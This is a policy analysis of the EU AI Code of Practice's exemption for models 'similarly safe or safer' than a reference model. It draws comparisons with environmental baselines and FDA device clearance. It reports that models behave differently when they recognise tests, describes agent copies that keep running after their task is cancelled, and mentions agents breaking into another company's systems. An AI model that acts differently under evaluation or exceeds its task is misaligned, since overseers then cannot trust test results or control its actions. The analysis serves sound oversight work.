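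After release, evaluators normally get access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safety mitigations and, where available, the models' written reasoning. The Signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and ordinarily may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But if the model qualifies for cyber offence, the Code gives researchers studying cyberattacks no claim to this access, even if they have found serious problems in the developer's earlier models.

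The developer must base the six-monthly update on a new full risk assessment. However, the duty applies only to a developer's most capable models, and a model that is no more capable than an older one will often fall outside that group anyway. The Code also waives the update if the model has not changed or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

The exemption from publishing a summary is harder to interpret, but the better reading is that a developer may leave out only the risks for which its model qualifies. Measure 10.2 applies the exemption to a model that "is a similarly safe or safer model", without mentioning particular risks. A developer might argue that qualifying for one risk is enough, since the drafters wrote "for each identified systemic risk" in Measure 7.6 and could have done the same here. Yet the chapter also requires Signatories to interpret it in light of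 the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Withholding a summary of the loss-of-control assessment because the model is no better at hacking than the reference model would not serve that aim.

Each of the four duties involves independent testers, the AI Office or the public, so the exemption removes outside checks on the developer's judgement more than it reduces the developer's own work.

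### What the developer must still do

The developer must still carry out the Code's ordinary steps, including its own tests, and may release the model only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Showing that the new model is no riskier than an older one is not enough. If the developer has made its own risk tiers stricter since the older model's release, the new model could match the older one and still be unacceptable.

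The developer must also still apply safety mitigations, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must protect the model against theft, unless the separate exemption for models weaker than an open-weight model applies. It must update the Model Report whenever something materially undermines the case for the model's acceptability. A serious incident involving a similar model can do this, and safe reference models count as similar under the Code. An incident involving the reference model could therefore force the developer to reassess the new one.

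A developer that uses the exemption must explain in the Model Report how the reference model meets the conditions of Appendix 2.1 and how the new model meets those of Appendix 2.2 (Measure 7.3). If no independent evaluator took part, it must also explain why (Measure 7.4). The AI Office can then challenge these written explanations.

The AI Office might not receive the justification for using the safe reference model exemption in time. A Signatory may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith and the Signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must cover the reasons for releasing the model and any material changes in the risk landscape, but it does not have to justify using the exemption. The model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learned which reference model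 the Signatory had used.

It is less clear whether the developer may also reduce its internal testing. Appendix 2.2 mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, and METR's template allows lighter evaluations and simpler reporting for similarly safe or safer models. But the chapter has no clause that expressly reduces internal testing for such models. The closest provision is a general rule that a developer need not repeat parts of the same model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. METR warns that its template may not fully comply with the Code.

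### A model that qualifies for cyber offence but not loss of control

Suppose a company released a model called Alder in February 2026. The company carried out the full assessment, with outside evaluators, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. It has had no reason since then to doubt that finding. Because Alder is the company's own model, the Code assumes the company has sufficient visibility into it. Alder can therefore serve as a safe reference model for all the risks.

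The company wants to release Birch in September. It made Birch by training Alder further on office work, and the two models are the same size and cost the same to run. Unlike Alder, Birch can work unattended for several days, keep notes between sessions and start copies of itself to share a task.

The company first considers cyber offence. Its staff expect criminals to misuse Birch in the same ways as Alder, mainly to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. On 500 hacking tasks, with the safeguards off, Alder solves 310 (62%) and Birch 240 (48%), because the office training has weakened Birch's programming skills. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so even at the low end of that range Birch is about 8 points worse than Alder.

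The company must still consider whether Birch's new abilities could raise the cyber risk. A model that can work for days might carry out a long attack that Alder could not sustain. Suppose the company tests this with week-long simulated attacks, and Birch does worse than Alder because it makes mistakes early and never recovers. If the staff find no other reason for concern, Birch qualifies as similarly safe or safer than Alder with respect to cyber offence.

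The result could change if Birch cost a fifth as much to run as Alder. A criminal could then make 500 attempts with Birch for the price of 100 with Alder. If each model's success rate stayed the same, Birch would solve 240 tasks and Alder 62. Birch would still have the lower benchmark score, but its lower price would be a known difference that could materially increase the risk.

For loss of control, Birch does not qualify, even though it scores no higher than Alder on a one-hour test of whether a model can copy itself to another server. First, somebody could start a dozen copies of Birch, forget about them and find days later that they had kept working after the main task was cancelled, a scenario that did not exist with Alder. Second, the ability to start copies and work unattended is a known difference that could materially raise the risk. Either point would be enough to rule Birch out.

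Harmful manipulation is harder to judge. Birch may be no more persuasive than Alder in a single conversation, but notes from earlier sessions could help it tailor its arguments to one person over several weeks. The Code mentions personalised targeting and interactions over many turns. A cautious company would not treat Birch as qualifying unless it had tested the model's persuasiveness over several sessions.

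Suppose that, for chemical and biological risks, the scenarios are unchanged, Birch scores well below Alder, and the staff find no relevant difference. Birch then qualifies for those risks and for cyber offence. The company can skip outside evaluation and post-release access for evaluators in these two categories, but must arrange both for loss of control and manipulation. It is not exempt from six-monthly updates, and on the better reading of Measure 10.2 it should publish a summary that covers at least loss of control and manipulation.

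### Whether light-weight benchmarks are good enough

A test that compares two models can be cruder than one that estimates how much harm a model could do. METR's template notes that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to the capacity for real-world harm. This is a serious problem for a developer deciding whether a score of 48% is acceptable, but it matters less for one checking whether Birch is better at hacking than Alder, because a test can rank two similar models correctly even if nobody knows what the scores mean in practice.

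The ranking is useless if the test is too easy. If the reference model scores 100%, no model can score higher, so every new model passes. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports that six leading models scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, with DeepSeek's R1 at 0.98 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 1.00. On HarmBench, a harder test, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and R1 only 0.47. A developer with only the easier results would have thought the two models almost equally safe. These tests are relevant to comparing models' safety mitigations and propensities, not their dangerous abilities, but an easy hacking test could hide a difference in the same way.

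Tests can also understate a model's abilities. If Alder and Birch both refuse most hacking tasks, both will score close to zero, which shows only that their safeguards worked during the test. A criminal who got around the safeguards might find Birch much more capable than Alder. The Code partly addresses this because developers must run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which requires them to draw out a model's full abilities, for example by adjusting its training or giving it better tools.

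Small benchmarks are too imprecise to show that two models are equal. Suppose Alder solves 62 of 100 tasks and Birch solves 60. If the tasks are a random sample, the 95% range for the difference runs from Birch being about 16 points worse to about 12 points better. Narrowing that range to 2 points either side of the estimate would take about 4,600 tasks, though fewer would be needed if both models attempted the same tasks several times. If developers could treat any statistically insignificant difference as "negligible", using a smaller benchmark would make it easier to qualify. The safety margin should prevent this. On a sensible reading, the developer has to show that Birch is unlikely to be materially better, not just fail to find a difference.

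Another problem arises if models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked them to tell the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Later that year OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when aware they were being tested.

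This could distort a comparison between an old model and a new one. The errors would roughly cancel out if both models held back by the same amount in tests, but if the newer model recognised tests more often and held back more, its score would be too low relative to the older model's and it would look safer than it was. The Code requires developers to minimise the risk of such deception, but it does not set out how to check that the two models are equally affected.

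Short tests are especially weak evidence about loss of control, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Exam questions would not show whether a model was likely to break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did.

Light-weight benchmarks are adequate for catching a clear increase in ability and for confirming that a near-copy of a well-tested model has not changed much. They become less reliable as the two models' training, tools and uses diverge. The comparison then depends mostly on the conditions on scenarios and known differences, which both rely on the developer's judgement. This is a reason to keep outside evaluators for new kinds of model, even if those models score no higher than the reference model.

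### No description of the world without the model

The Code compares a new model with an old one, while EIA compares the future with a project to the future without it. These comparisons can give different answers. For example, a second road that adds as much zinc to a river as the first pollutes no more than the first, but it doubles the amount of zinc the river receives from the roads.

Birch could add risk in the same way even if it were no more dangerous than Alder. The total risk might hardly change if Alder's users switched to Birch, but if the company gave Birch away free and it reached ten times as many people, there would be more chances for someone to misuse it. The Code lists the number of users as a possible source of systemic risk, so a careful developer should consider it when looking for reasons the risk might have increased. But Appendix 2.2 does not explicitly require the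 developer to estimate the combined risk from both models.

The Code has no equivalent of the Directive's requirement to outline how the environment would evolve without the project. Three provisions come close:

- Measure 3.1 requires developers to gather information that is not tied to a particular model. The suggested methods include analysing the capabilities of other models on the market, reviewing past incidents, and forecasting trends in computing power and algorithms. This is much of the material for a baseline, but the developer does not have to use it to describe how the risk would develop if it withheld its model.
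- Measure 7.5 requires the Model Report to help the AI Office understand whether the model will materially change the "systemic risk landscape". This is the closest to what EIA requires, because it concerns the change that the model causes. However, the examples are mostly technical advances, such as a new architecture or a more efficient way to train a model across several sites.
- Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. This is a forecast, but only of the developer's own models.

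In the blackout example, an EIA-style report would give the current yearly chance of a blackout and the chance next year with and without the new model. Under the Code, the developer estimates the risk from its model and may express it as a qualitative score such as "moderate". A reader could not tell from that score how much of the risk would remain if the developer never released the model.

The AI Office might not have a forecast of its own either. In a July 2025 statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that nobody at the Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the Office's work. They recommended a technical foresight unit to do so. Such a unit could produce one shared forecast, which would take less work and be more consistent than having each developer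 predict its rivals' releases.

### Drafts, guidance and use so far

The independent experts who wrote the Code produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments until 15 January 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final version of the chapter has ten. Compared with the official text, Zacherl's copy has a more detailed benchmark rule and a shorter list of differences to consider, which omits architecture and affordances. These discrepancies may be traces of late changes to Appendix 2, but Zacherl asks readers to treat any discrepancy as his own error.

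The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that the training threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The safe reference model would then do little to reduce the burden on small companies, because a company with its first model in the class would usually have nothing to compare it with. The chairs proposed other remedies, such as raising the threshold and making it easier for a company to show that its model does not belong in the class.

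No Signatory appears to have announced using the exemption. That is weak evidence that none has, because the exemption can also remove the duty to publish the Model Report's summary, where outsiders would be most likely to read about it. Signatories send their justification to the AI Office. A company could disclose its use of the exemption, and the Commission could publish the number of cases without revealing trade secrets.

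The chairs asked the AI Office to give continuing guidance on complying with the chapter as AI develops. The Code leaves several important terms undefined, including "light-weight", "negligible" and "material". According to the European Commission, the Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could start by agreeing how large a benchmark must be and how the safety margin affects a close result. Otherwise, two companies with the same scores could reach opposite conclusions about whether they need outside evaluators.

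## Earlier permits as the baseline, and models already on the market in July 2025

A developer can use a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 as a safe reference model even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. Environmental authorities have faced a similar problem for decades, because many factories, farms and quarries hold permits that officials granted without a proper assessment. When the owner of such a site wants to change it, the authority must decide whether the old permit can serve as the baseline.

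Suppose a factory's permit from the 1970s lets it emit 100 kg of nitrogen oxides a day, but it emits 60 kg. Its owner plans an extension that would raise emissions to 90 kg.

| Baseline | Before the extension (kg a day) | With the extension (kg a day) | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the permit allows | 100 | 90 | 10 kg less |
| What the factory actually emits | 60 | 90 | 30 kg more |
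| None | not counted | 90 | 90 kg |

The extension looks like an improvement when compared with the permit, although the factory would pollute 50% more than it does now. Courts in California and the Netherlands have stopped authorities from using a permit in this way to decide whether a project needs a full assessment. California's highest court told the authority to compare the project with actual conditions, while the Dutch court ruled that this decision should not use a baseline at all.

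### A refinery's permitted maximum

In 2003 ConocoPhillips proposed to make ultra-low-sulphur diesel at its refinery in Wilmington, Los Angeles, to comply with new limits on sulphur in fuel. The company needed to install new equipment and to run four boilers and its steam and electricity plant much harder. Existing permits capped the heat that each boiler and the plant could produce.

The regional air quality agency calculated that making the extra steam would add between 201 and 420 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day. These gases contribute to smog and aggravate respiratory disease. The agency's threshold for a significant effect was 55 pounds a day, and California law requires a full environmental report for a project that may have a significant effect. But the agency decided no report was necessary. The boilers would stay within their permits, so it counted the additional pollution as part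 of the baseline.

An environmental group, two trade union bodies and local residents sued. In *Communities for a Better Environment v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2010), all seven judges of the Supreme Court of California ruled against the agency and ordered a full report. They held that the baseline is normally the physical conditions that exist when the analysis begins. In ordinary operation, a boiler ran at its maximum only when another was shut down for maintenance, so a refinery with all four at full power did not realistically describe the status quo. The agency had compared the project with what could have happened instead of what was happening, and the judges called the result "illusory".

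ConocoPhillips argued that its permits gave it a right to run the boilers at full power, and that the time limit for challenging those permits had passed. The judges replied that nobody was challenging the permits, and that the company could go on running its boilers as before, whatever the report on the diesel project concluded. Even if the permits prevented the agency from imposing a particular remedy, they would not excuse it from finding out the project's effects. For the same reason, the judges saw nothing retroactive in assessing a new project that used old equipment.

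The judges let the agency decide how to measure actual emissions, which varied with the season, the supply of crude oil and the market. They warned that relying too heavily on short-term averages might encourage companies to raise production temporarily to get a higher baseline. An agency can still choose a high baseline. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that in 2020 a California appeal court accepted a baseline at the 98th percentile of a refinery's emissions, close to their peak, because the law does not require an average.

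Actual conditions can also include damage that nobody had permission to cause. The Supreme Court of California relied partly on earlier decisions about an illegally mined quarry site and an airport that had expanded without a required permit. In both cases the baseline was the site as it stood.

### Netting nitrogen against an old permit

Nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry settles on Dutch nature reserves and harms plants that need poor soil. Many of these reserves belong to Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected sites. Under the Habitats Directive, an authority must carry out a detailed assessment of any project likely to affect such a site significantly, and may approve the project only if certain that it will not damage the site's integrity. A preliminary check determines whether a project needs this assessment and, in the Netherlands, a nature permit.

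For years, Dutch businesses could pass the preliminary check by "internal netting", which means subtracting the nitrogen already permitted at a location from the nitrogen that a new project there would emit. The permitted amount is called the reference situation. It normally comes from the site's existing nature permit. If there is none, it comes from the environmental consent in force when the Habitats Directive began to protect the nature reserve, or from a later consent that allowed less harm. Between January 2020 and December 2024, a project that caused no increase over the reference situation needed no nature permit.

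The Dutch Council of State (Raad van State, 2024), the highest court for such disputes, ended this practice on 18 December 2024 in a case about Rendac, a company that processes dead animals and animal waste. Rendac wanted to convert a boiler, add a biogas engine and change the operating hours of its other engines. The province took the reference situation from a 2017 permit, granted under a national nitrogen programme that let authorities approve projects without assessing each one individually. The permit covered an engine and a combined heat and power plant that did not exist at the site, so some of the nitrogen emissions that the province subtracted were not occurring.

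The judges held that an authority may no longer compare a project with the earlier permitted situation in the preliminary check. They based this on rulings by the EU Court of Justice that authorities must, at that stage, ignore measures meant to reduce a project's harm, apart from standard features of all projects of the same kind. The authority must now consider the whole project as it will be after the change. If a farmer with three barns wants to modify two and build a fourth, the authority must consider the emissions of all four.

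The owner of a project can still use netting in the detailed assessment to show that the project can go ahead. The owner must show that the old activity will really be cut back or stopped, and that nobody can use the same reduction twice. The authority must also be satisfied that the reduction is not already needed to protect the reserve. If a heath is deteriorating and the province must cut nitrogen to save it, the closure of an old barn may have to benefit the heath instead of making room for a new barn.

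The environmental groups in the case had also argued that a permit granted without an adequate assessment should not count as the reference situation unless somebody reassessed it. The judges disagreed, holding that a final permit of unlimited duration can still count, including for parts that the owner has not built but still lawfully could. They acknowledged that this might harm nature, because an owner could use emissions that stopped years ago to justify new ones. But they reasoned that many more projects would now need a permit, which would give provinces an opportunity to restrict the use of these unused rights.

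### What followed in the Netherlands

The new rule applied immediately, even to pending cases. Businesses that had relied on the old rule to start an activity between 2020 and the end of 2024 received a grace period until 1 January 2030. During that period, the authorities cannot order them to stop merely because they lack a permit, but can still intervene to prevent serious damage to a reserve. According to Omroep Brabant's *Amercentrale en Rendac hebben mogelijk alsnog stikstofvergunning nodig*, nobody knew how many businesses this involved. In Westerwolde Actueel's *Raad van State bevestigt dat Groningen voldoende natuurmaatregelen rond Liefstinghsbroek neemt* (2026), the province of Groningen says that authorities have hardly been able to grant permits since December 2024 because nature reserves are deteriorating.

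A full assessment can still end in approval. The court later extended the rule to municipal zoning plans. Gemeente.nu's *Ook bij bestemmingsplannen verandert de aanpak van intern salderen* describes how the town of Rijswijk satisfied the rule for a plan that includes 1,000 homes.

Old permits have also survived direct challenges. Milieudefensie, an environmental organisation, asked the province of Groningen to withdraw a permit for a dairy farm expansion that the farmer had never built. The province had granted the permit under the old nitrogen programme, and it withdrew only part of it. In 2026 the court let the rest stand because the province had done enough to protect the reserve, about 14 km away, mainly by moving another dairy farm and improving the water supply. The inadequate assessment did not make the permit void, but the province had to deal with the damage in some other way.

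The Dutch government now wants to exempt the smallest emitters from needing a permit. In November 2026 it sent parliament a bill with new emission targets, and Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the date for a minimum threshold below which a project would need no permit. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil eerder kleine stikstofuitstoot vergunningvrij* reports that legal experts expect the courts to reject the threshold, while the minister believes the accompanying measures deal with the legal risk. He also wants to stop many small projects from gaining approval one after another, since their combined emissions could be large.

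### A Danish trout farm

The EU Court of Justice dealt with an inadequate earlier assessment in *Dansk Akvakultur v Miljø- og Fødevareklagenævnet* (2022), usually known as *AquaPri* after the company that owned the fish farm. AquaPri breeds rainbow trout near a Natura 2000 site. In 2006 it asked to increase its permitted nitrogen discharge from 15.6 to 16.47 tonnes. The authority approved the increase without considering that three neighbouring fish farms were expanding too. A review body noticed the mistake but let the permit stand.

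The permit required AquaPri to apply for a new authorisation by March 2014. The company applied without asking to discharge more nitrogen, and the authority approved the application. An appeals board annulled that decision in 2018, partly because nobody had properly assessed the four farms together in 2006. AquaPri could reply that nothing at the farm had changed.

The Court of Justice held that an authority does not, in principle, have to reassess an activity that continues unchanged under an existing permit. Otherwise, businesses could not rely on their permits. But when national law requires a new authorisation and the earlier assessment ignored neighbouring projects, the authority must carry out a proper assessment before granting the authorisation. It may use earlier studies if they are relevant, complete, precise and definitive. These can rule out a risk only if the scientific and environmental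 data have not changed and no other project has been overlooked.

The Court also required member states to remedy the original mistake. They might review the activity's effects, or suspend or revoke the permit within a reasonable time, taking into account how far the business had relied on it. The state may have to compensate a business that loses its permit because of the authority's mistake. This is a sensible way to share the burden, because the business can normally continue the activity but cannot use a defective assessment as proof that it is harmless.

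### Changes and extensions under the EIA Directive

The closest counterpart in EIA to the Code's lighter treatment of similar models is the procedure for changes to existing projects. A change or extension always needs an EIA if it is large enough by itself to meet the thresholds in Annex I of the Directive, which lists the biggest projects. One example is widening a two-lane road to four lanes over 10 km or more. Annex II covers other changes that may have significant adverse effects. The national authority screens these changes case by case or by using thresholds.

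In screening, the authority considers the size and design of the whole project, the sensitivity of its location, and how its effects would combine with those of other existing or approved projects. A road widening that adds only 1 µg/l of zinc to a river could therefore need an EIA if the existing road and a nearby warehouse park have already brought the river close to its zinc limit. If the authority requires an EIA, the usual baseline rules of Annex IV, point 3, apply.

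The original project only has to be "already authorised, executed or in the process of being executed". It need not have had an EIA, and many original projects did not, because the first directive did not require member states to carry out assessments until July 1988. Unassessed factories and roads can therefore form part of the baseline under EU law, much as older models can under the Code.

The Court of Justice has limited what owners can gain from this. In a 2008 case about Liège airport in Belgium, it held that an authority assessing changes to the runways and buildings must count the extra flights that the changes are meant to allow. The reasoning is similar to that about the refinery's boilers. In a 2004 case, planning authorities had set new conditions so that work could resume at an English quarry under a long-dormant permission from 1947. The Court treated that decision as a new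 consent, so the authorities had to consider whether the quarry needed an EIA. However, continuing to operate a site without physical works is usually not a "project" under the EIA Directive.

A negative screening decision spares the developer more work than the Code's exemption does, because no EIA is then required. But a public authority makes that decision and may have to defend it in court, whereas an AI developer assesses its own model.

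### Why the Code accepts older models

A model released before publication can serve as a safe reference model without the full assessment, finding of acceptable risk and Model Report that Samwald and colleagues ask of newer models, but it must still meet the other conditions. The four models that CSET counted in the systemic-risk class in July 2025, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were all released before the Code was published.

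The drafters had a good practical reason for this. When they published the Code, no model had completed its assessment and the AI Office had no Model Reports, so an exemption limited to assessed models would at first have covered none. Under that rule, a company making a small update to its chatbot in September 2025 would have had to look for outside evaluators to test the update, while the nearly identical original stayed on sale without any such test.

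Developers of older models also broke no rule by omitting an assessment that did not yet exist. In the Danish case, by contrast, the state had a breach to put right. The AI Act takes a similar approach to the transition, giving providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

Some of these older models had been through serious testing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Public use provides further evidence, since by late 2026 every model on the older route had been available for more than a year, giving researchers, customers and criminals time to find its weaknesses. A developer that knows of serious misuse may no longer be able to use the model as a reference.

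The date is fixed, so no one can now release a model just to qualify. The route will matter less each year, because a new model must score no higher than its reference. The most advanced models of late 2026 can do far more than those of early 2025. The route remains useful mainly for smaller models, and for individual risks on which a newer model has not improved.

### The weakness of relying on a date

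A model's release date is not evidence that it is safe. The condition that there be no other reasonable grounds for concern serves as a check on a conclusion already reached when a model has been assessed, but for an older model it may be the only condition that concerns the level of risk. A developer that never looked for a danger could easily meet this condition, and the Code's requirement of a safety margin does not apply to it.

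Experience with an older model is useful for judging common problems, such as insulting replies or bad medical advice, but provides little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model raises the yearly chance of a regional blackout from 4% to 5%. The chance of a year without a blackout then falls from 96% to 95%, so a first year without a blackout would be almost no evidence that the model was harmless.

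A developer need not withdraw or reassess an older model merely because it cannot serve as a reference. It would have to assess the model only to obtain lighter duties for a new product, which weakens the objection that such assessment would be retroactive. The California judges drew the same distinction when they left the boilers' permits alone but refused to let them be used to hide the diesel project's pollution. They also noted that the earlier cases accepting lighter review involved changes to projects that authorities had already analysed, or existing facilities that continued without significant expansion.

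The Dutch ruling supports the same conclusion, although it does not transfer directly. The Raad van State let an inadequately assessed permit count within a full assessment, but not as a way to avoid one. A developer uses its older model to establish how much outside scrutiny the Code requires for the new one. However, the Dutch judges also excluded well-assessed permits from the preliminary check, so applying their rule to AI would end the whole exemption, not just the route for older models. The Code also still requires the developer's internal assessment, whereas a Dutch business that passed the preliminary check did not have to do a detailed assessment.

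The refinery case also suggests that a developer should compare a new model with the old one as people could actually use it. Suppose a company sold a model in early 2025 only as a chatbot, although its engineers had let it run code and control a browser in the laboratory. If the company then sold a new model with those tools to everyone, a comparison with the laboratory version would show no difference in tools. The company would be repeating the agency's mistake of treating what the boilers could do as what they did. The Code requires developers to consider differences in tools and other affordances, but the company would notice this difference only if it compared the new model with the version it had released.

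The date rule was reasonable as a transitional measure, but the Code sets no end date for it, whereas the Dutch court's grace period expires in 2030. The most natural end date would be August 2027, when the AI Act's own transition period ends. A Signatory that still sells an older model will then need to show that it has assessed the risks, and could use that assessment to support the comparison. But a model that its developer withdraws before August 2027 could serve as a reference indefinitely without anyone assessing it, because the Code requires only that it "has been" placed on the market.

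Until then, the AI Office could narrow the gap through guidance, since Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with such guidance. The Office could ask developers to show what testing they had done on the older model for the risk in question, and whether newer methods would change the result. This would add little work for developers with good records, while those with none could still release their new models if they brought in outside evaluators.

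## Medical devices cleared by comparison, and chains of similar models

In 1976 the US Congress faced a problem like the one the Code's date rule addresses. It had decided that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should review new medical devices before sale, but hospitals were already using many devices that no regulator had examined. Congress let manufacturers use those older devices as comparators for new ones. In 1990 it also let them use newer devices, so a device cleared by comparison could become the comparator for the next. The Code may allow similar chains of AI models.

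### Substantial equivalence

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Manufacturers of Class III devices, which sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk, normally have to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most Class II devices, which pose moderate risk, take a shorter route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the "predicate".

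The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review by an independent advisory body, sets out the definition of equivalence that Congress adopted in 1990. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is also the same, it is equivalent. If its materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly, the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on the market and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. For example, the maker of a drug pump with a new battery might show that the battery lasts as long as the old one and does not overheat. A pump that chose the dose itself would raise a new question, whether it chooses correctly, because the old pump did not choose doses.

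The Code's test for a similarly safe or safer model is much closer to clearing medical devices by comparison than to an EIA baseline. Both tests compare a new product with an old one and check for new kinds of harm and for differences that matter. Neither requires forecasting what would happen if the new product never went on sale.

FDA staff decide whether a medical device is equivalent, whereas a Signatory to the Code judges its own model. An equivalent device can go on the market without a separate finding that it is safe, but a Signatory must still assess its model and find the risks acceptable.

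### The Institute of Medicine's review

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine whether the 510(k) route protected patients and promoted innovation as well as it could. The committee concluded that, with some exceptions, the route was not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that it could not be made to do so while the standard for clearance was equivalence to any previously cleared device.

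Its reasoning starts with the devices on the market in 1976. Expert panels sorted these into classes by type, but neither the panels nor the FDA assessed the clinical safety of individual devices. A manufacturer could then show that its new device was as safe as one of them, and a later manufacturer could show equivalence to the new device. Each comparison might be correct even though nobody had tested the first device.

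The committee recommended replacing the route once the FDA had gathered enough information to design a better one. It did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public health crisis, and it found decades of continued use somewhat reassuring. That reassurance is limited, because the committee also found the data on devices already in use too poor to show how much harm they did. The FDA's head of devices replied that the agency did not want to abolish the route, and Congress has kept it.

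The committee did allow for comparison as one part of the evidence for a device's safety, which is closer to how the Code uses comparison.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The best-known failure of the route is the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. Its metal ball and cup rubbed together and shed particles that could damage surrounding tissue. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008, according to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

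In that article, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the implant's predicates, then their predicates, and so on, and found 95 different devices. Manufacturers could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones. A new implant could therefore combine a cup from one earlier device with a ball from another, even if no patient had ever received the two together.

The case is partly a failure of classification. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that Congress had always meant Class III devices to go through full approval and told the FDA in 1990 to schedule the change. The FDA had not finished by December 2012, so high-risk implants like the ASR XL could still use the shorter route. The FDA cleared 228 Class III devices this way between 2003 and 2007, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of studies of US and European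 regulation. The hip implant is therefore weaker evidence against using the shorter route for moderate-risk devices, which the route was meant for.

Surgical meshes, which support weakened tissue, show how hard it can be to trace a chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined what public evidence there was on the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two had been on the market before 1976, and the FDA's website had no information on their safety. Six lacked the summary that the law requires. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results and included no clinical data. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a surgeon could not have found out from the public record why these meshes counted as safe.

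*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, uses the term "predicate creep" for repeated clearances in which each device differs slightly from the one before. One device might change the material, the next the power source, and a third the part of the body it is used on. The final device can then differ from the first in all three ways, even though no reviewer had to compare the two.

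### Devices whose predicates had been recalled

A voluntarily recalled device can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA formally removes it from the market or a court finds that it broke certain rules. Rita Redberg, one of the three researchers who traced the hip implant's ancestry, told her university, UCSF (2013), that companies had relied on recalled or withdrawn devices as predicates.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), in the medical journal JAMA, studied the descendants of such devices. The researchers started with all 156 devices cleared under 510(k) that were subject to the most serious type of recall, for a high probability of serious harm or death, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify the predicates of 127, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate with a recall of the same type. Devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely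 to have a serious recall themselves as matched devices whose predicates had no such recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

The 44% figure covers only devices that had themselves been recalled, not all devices. The ratio of 6.4 is more informative, but it does not prove that copying a faulty design caused the later recalls. Some types of device, such as ventilators, may be prone to serious faults whatever their ancestry, and matching may not fully remove that difference. Even so, a recall in a device's ancestry is a good reason to examine the device more closely.

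Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) studied other features of predicates in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive reports that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled. According to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), devices that cited several predicates also had more recalls, perhaps because combining features of different devices has unexpected effects.

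### The case for the 510(k) route

A manufacturer that changes the handle of a surgical instrument should not have to run a clinical trial, and many devices have too few users for a large one. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, describes clearance by comparison as faster and cheaper than the review of a novel device, but warns that long chains make a device's justification hard to follow. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the study with Everhart, said that the route "energizes innovation and competition" and that the FDA could supplement it with more guidance. The Institute of Medicine, however, found that the data needed to judge its effect on innovation did not exist.

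Most devices cleared this way are not recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, estimates that 12.6% of them were recalled within nine years, compared with 32.0% of devices that went through full approval. For the most serious recalls, the figures are 0.9% and 5.8%. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023 had been recalled, and 0.3% had had the most serious type of recall.

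These rates make the figures less alarming. Devices cleared by comparison accounted for 71% of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, but they also made up most of the devices that the FDA reviewed. Even 6.4 times a risk of 0.9% would still be less than 6%, although the two numbers come from different samples.

However, the low recall rate does not show that comparison works as well as full approval, because the devices that need full approval include heart valves and pacemakers, which are more dangerous when they fail. A fair test would put similar devices through both processes and count the injuries. Recall rates also miss unnoticed faults and are weak evidence about rare disasters.

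### What the FDA has changed

The FDA has kept this route but tightened its rules. In 2014 it issued guidance that stopped manufacturers from using one predicate to show the same intended use and another to show the same technology. In 2016 it ordered makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to apply for full approval if they wanted to keep selling them.

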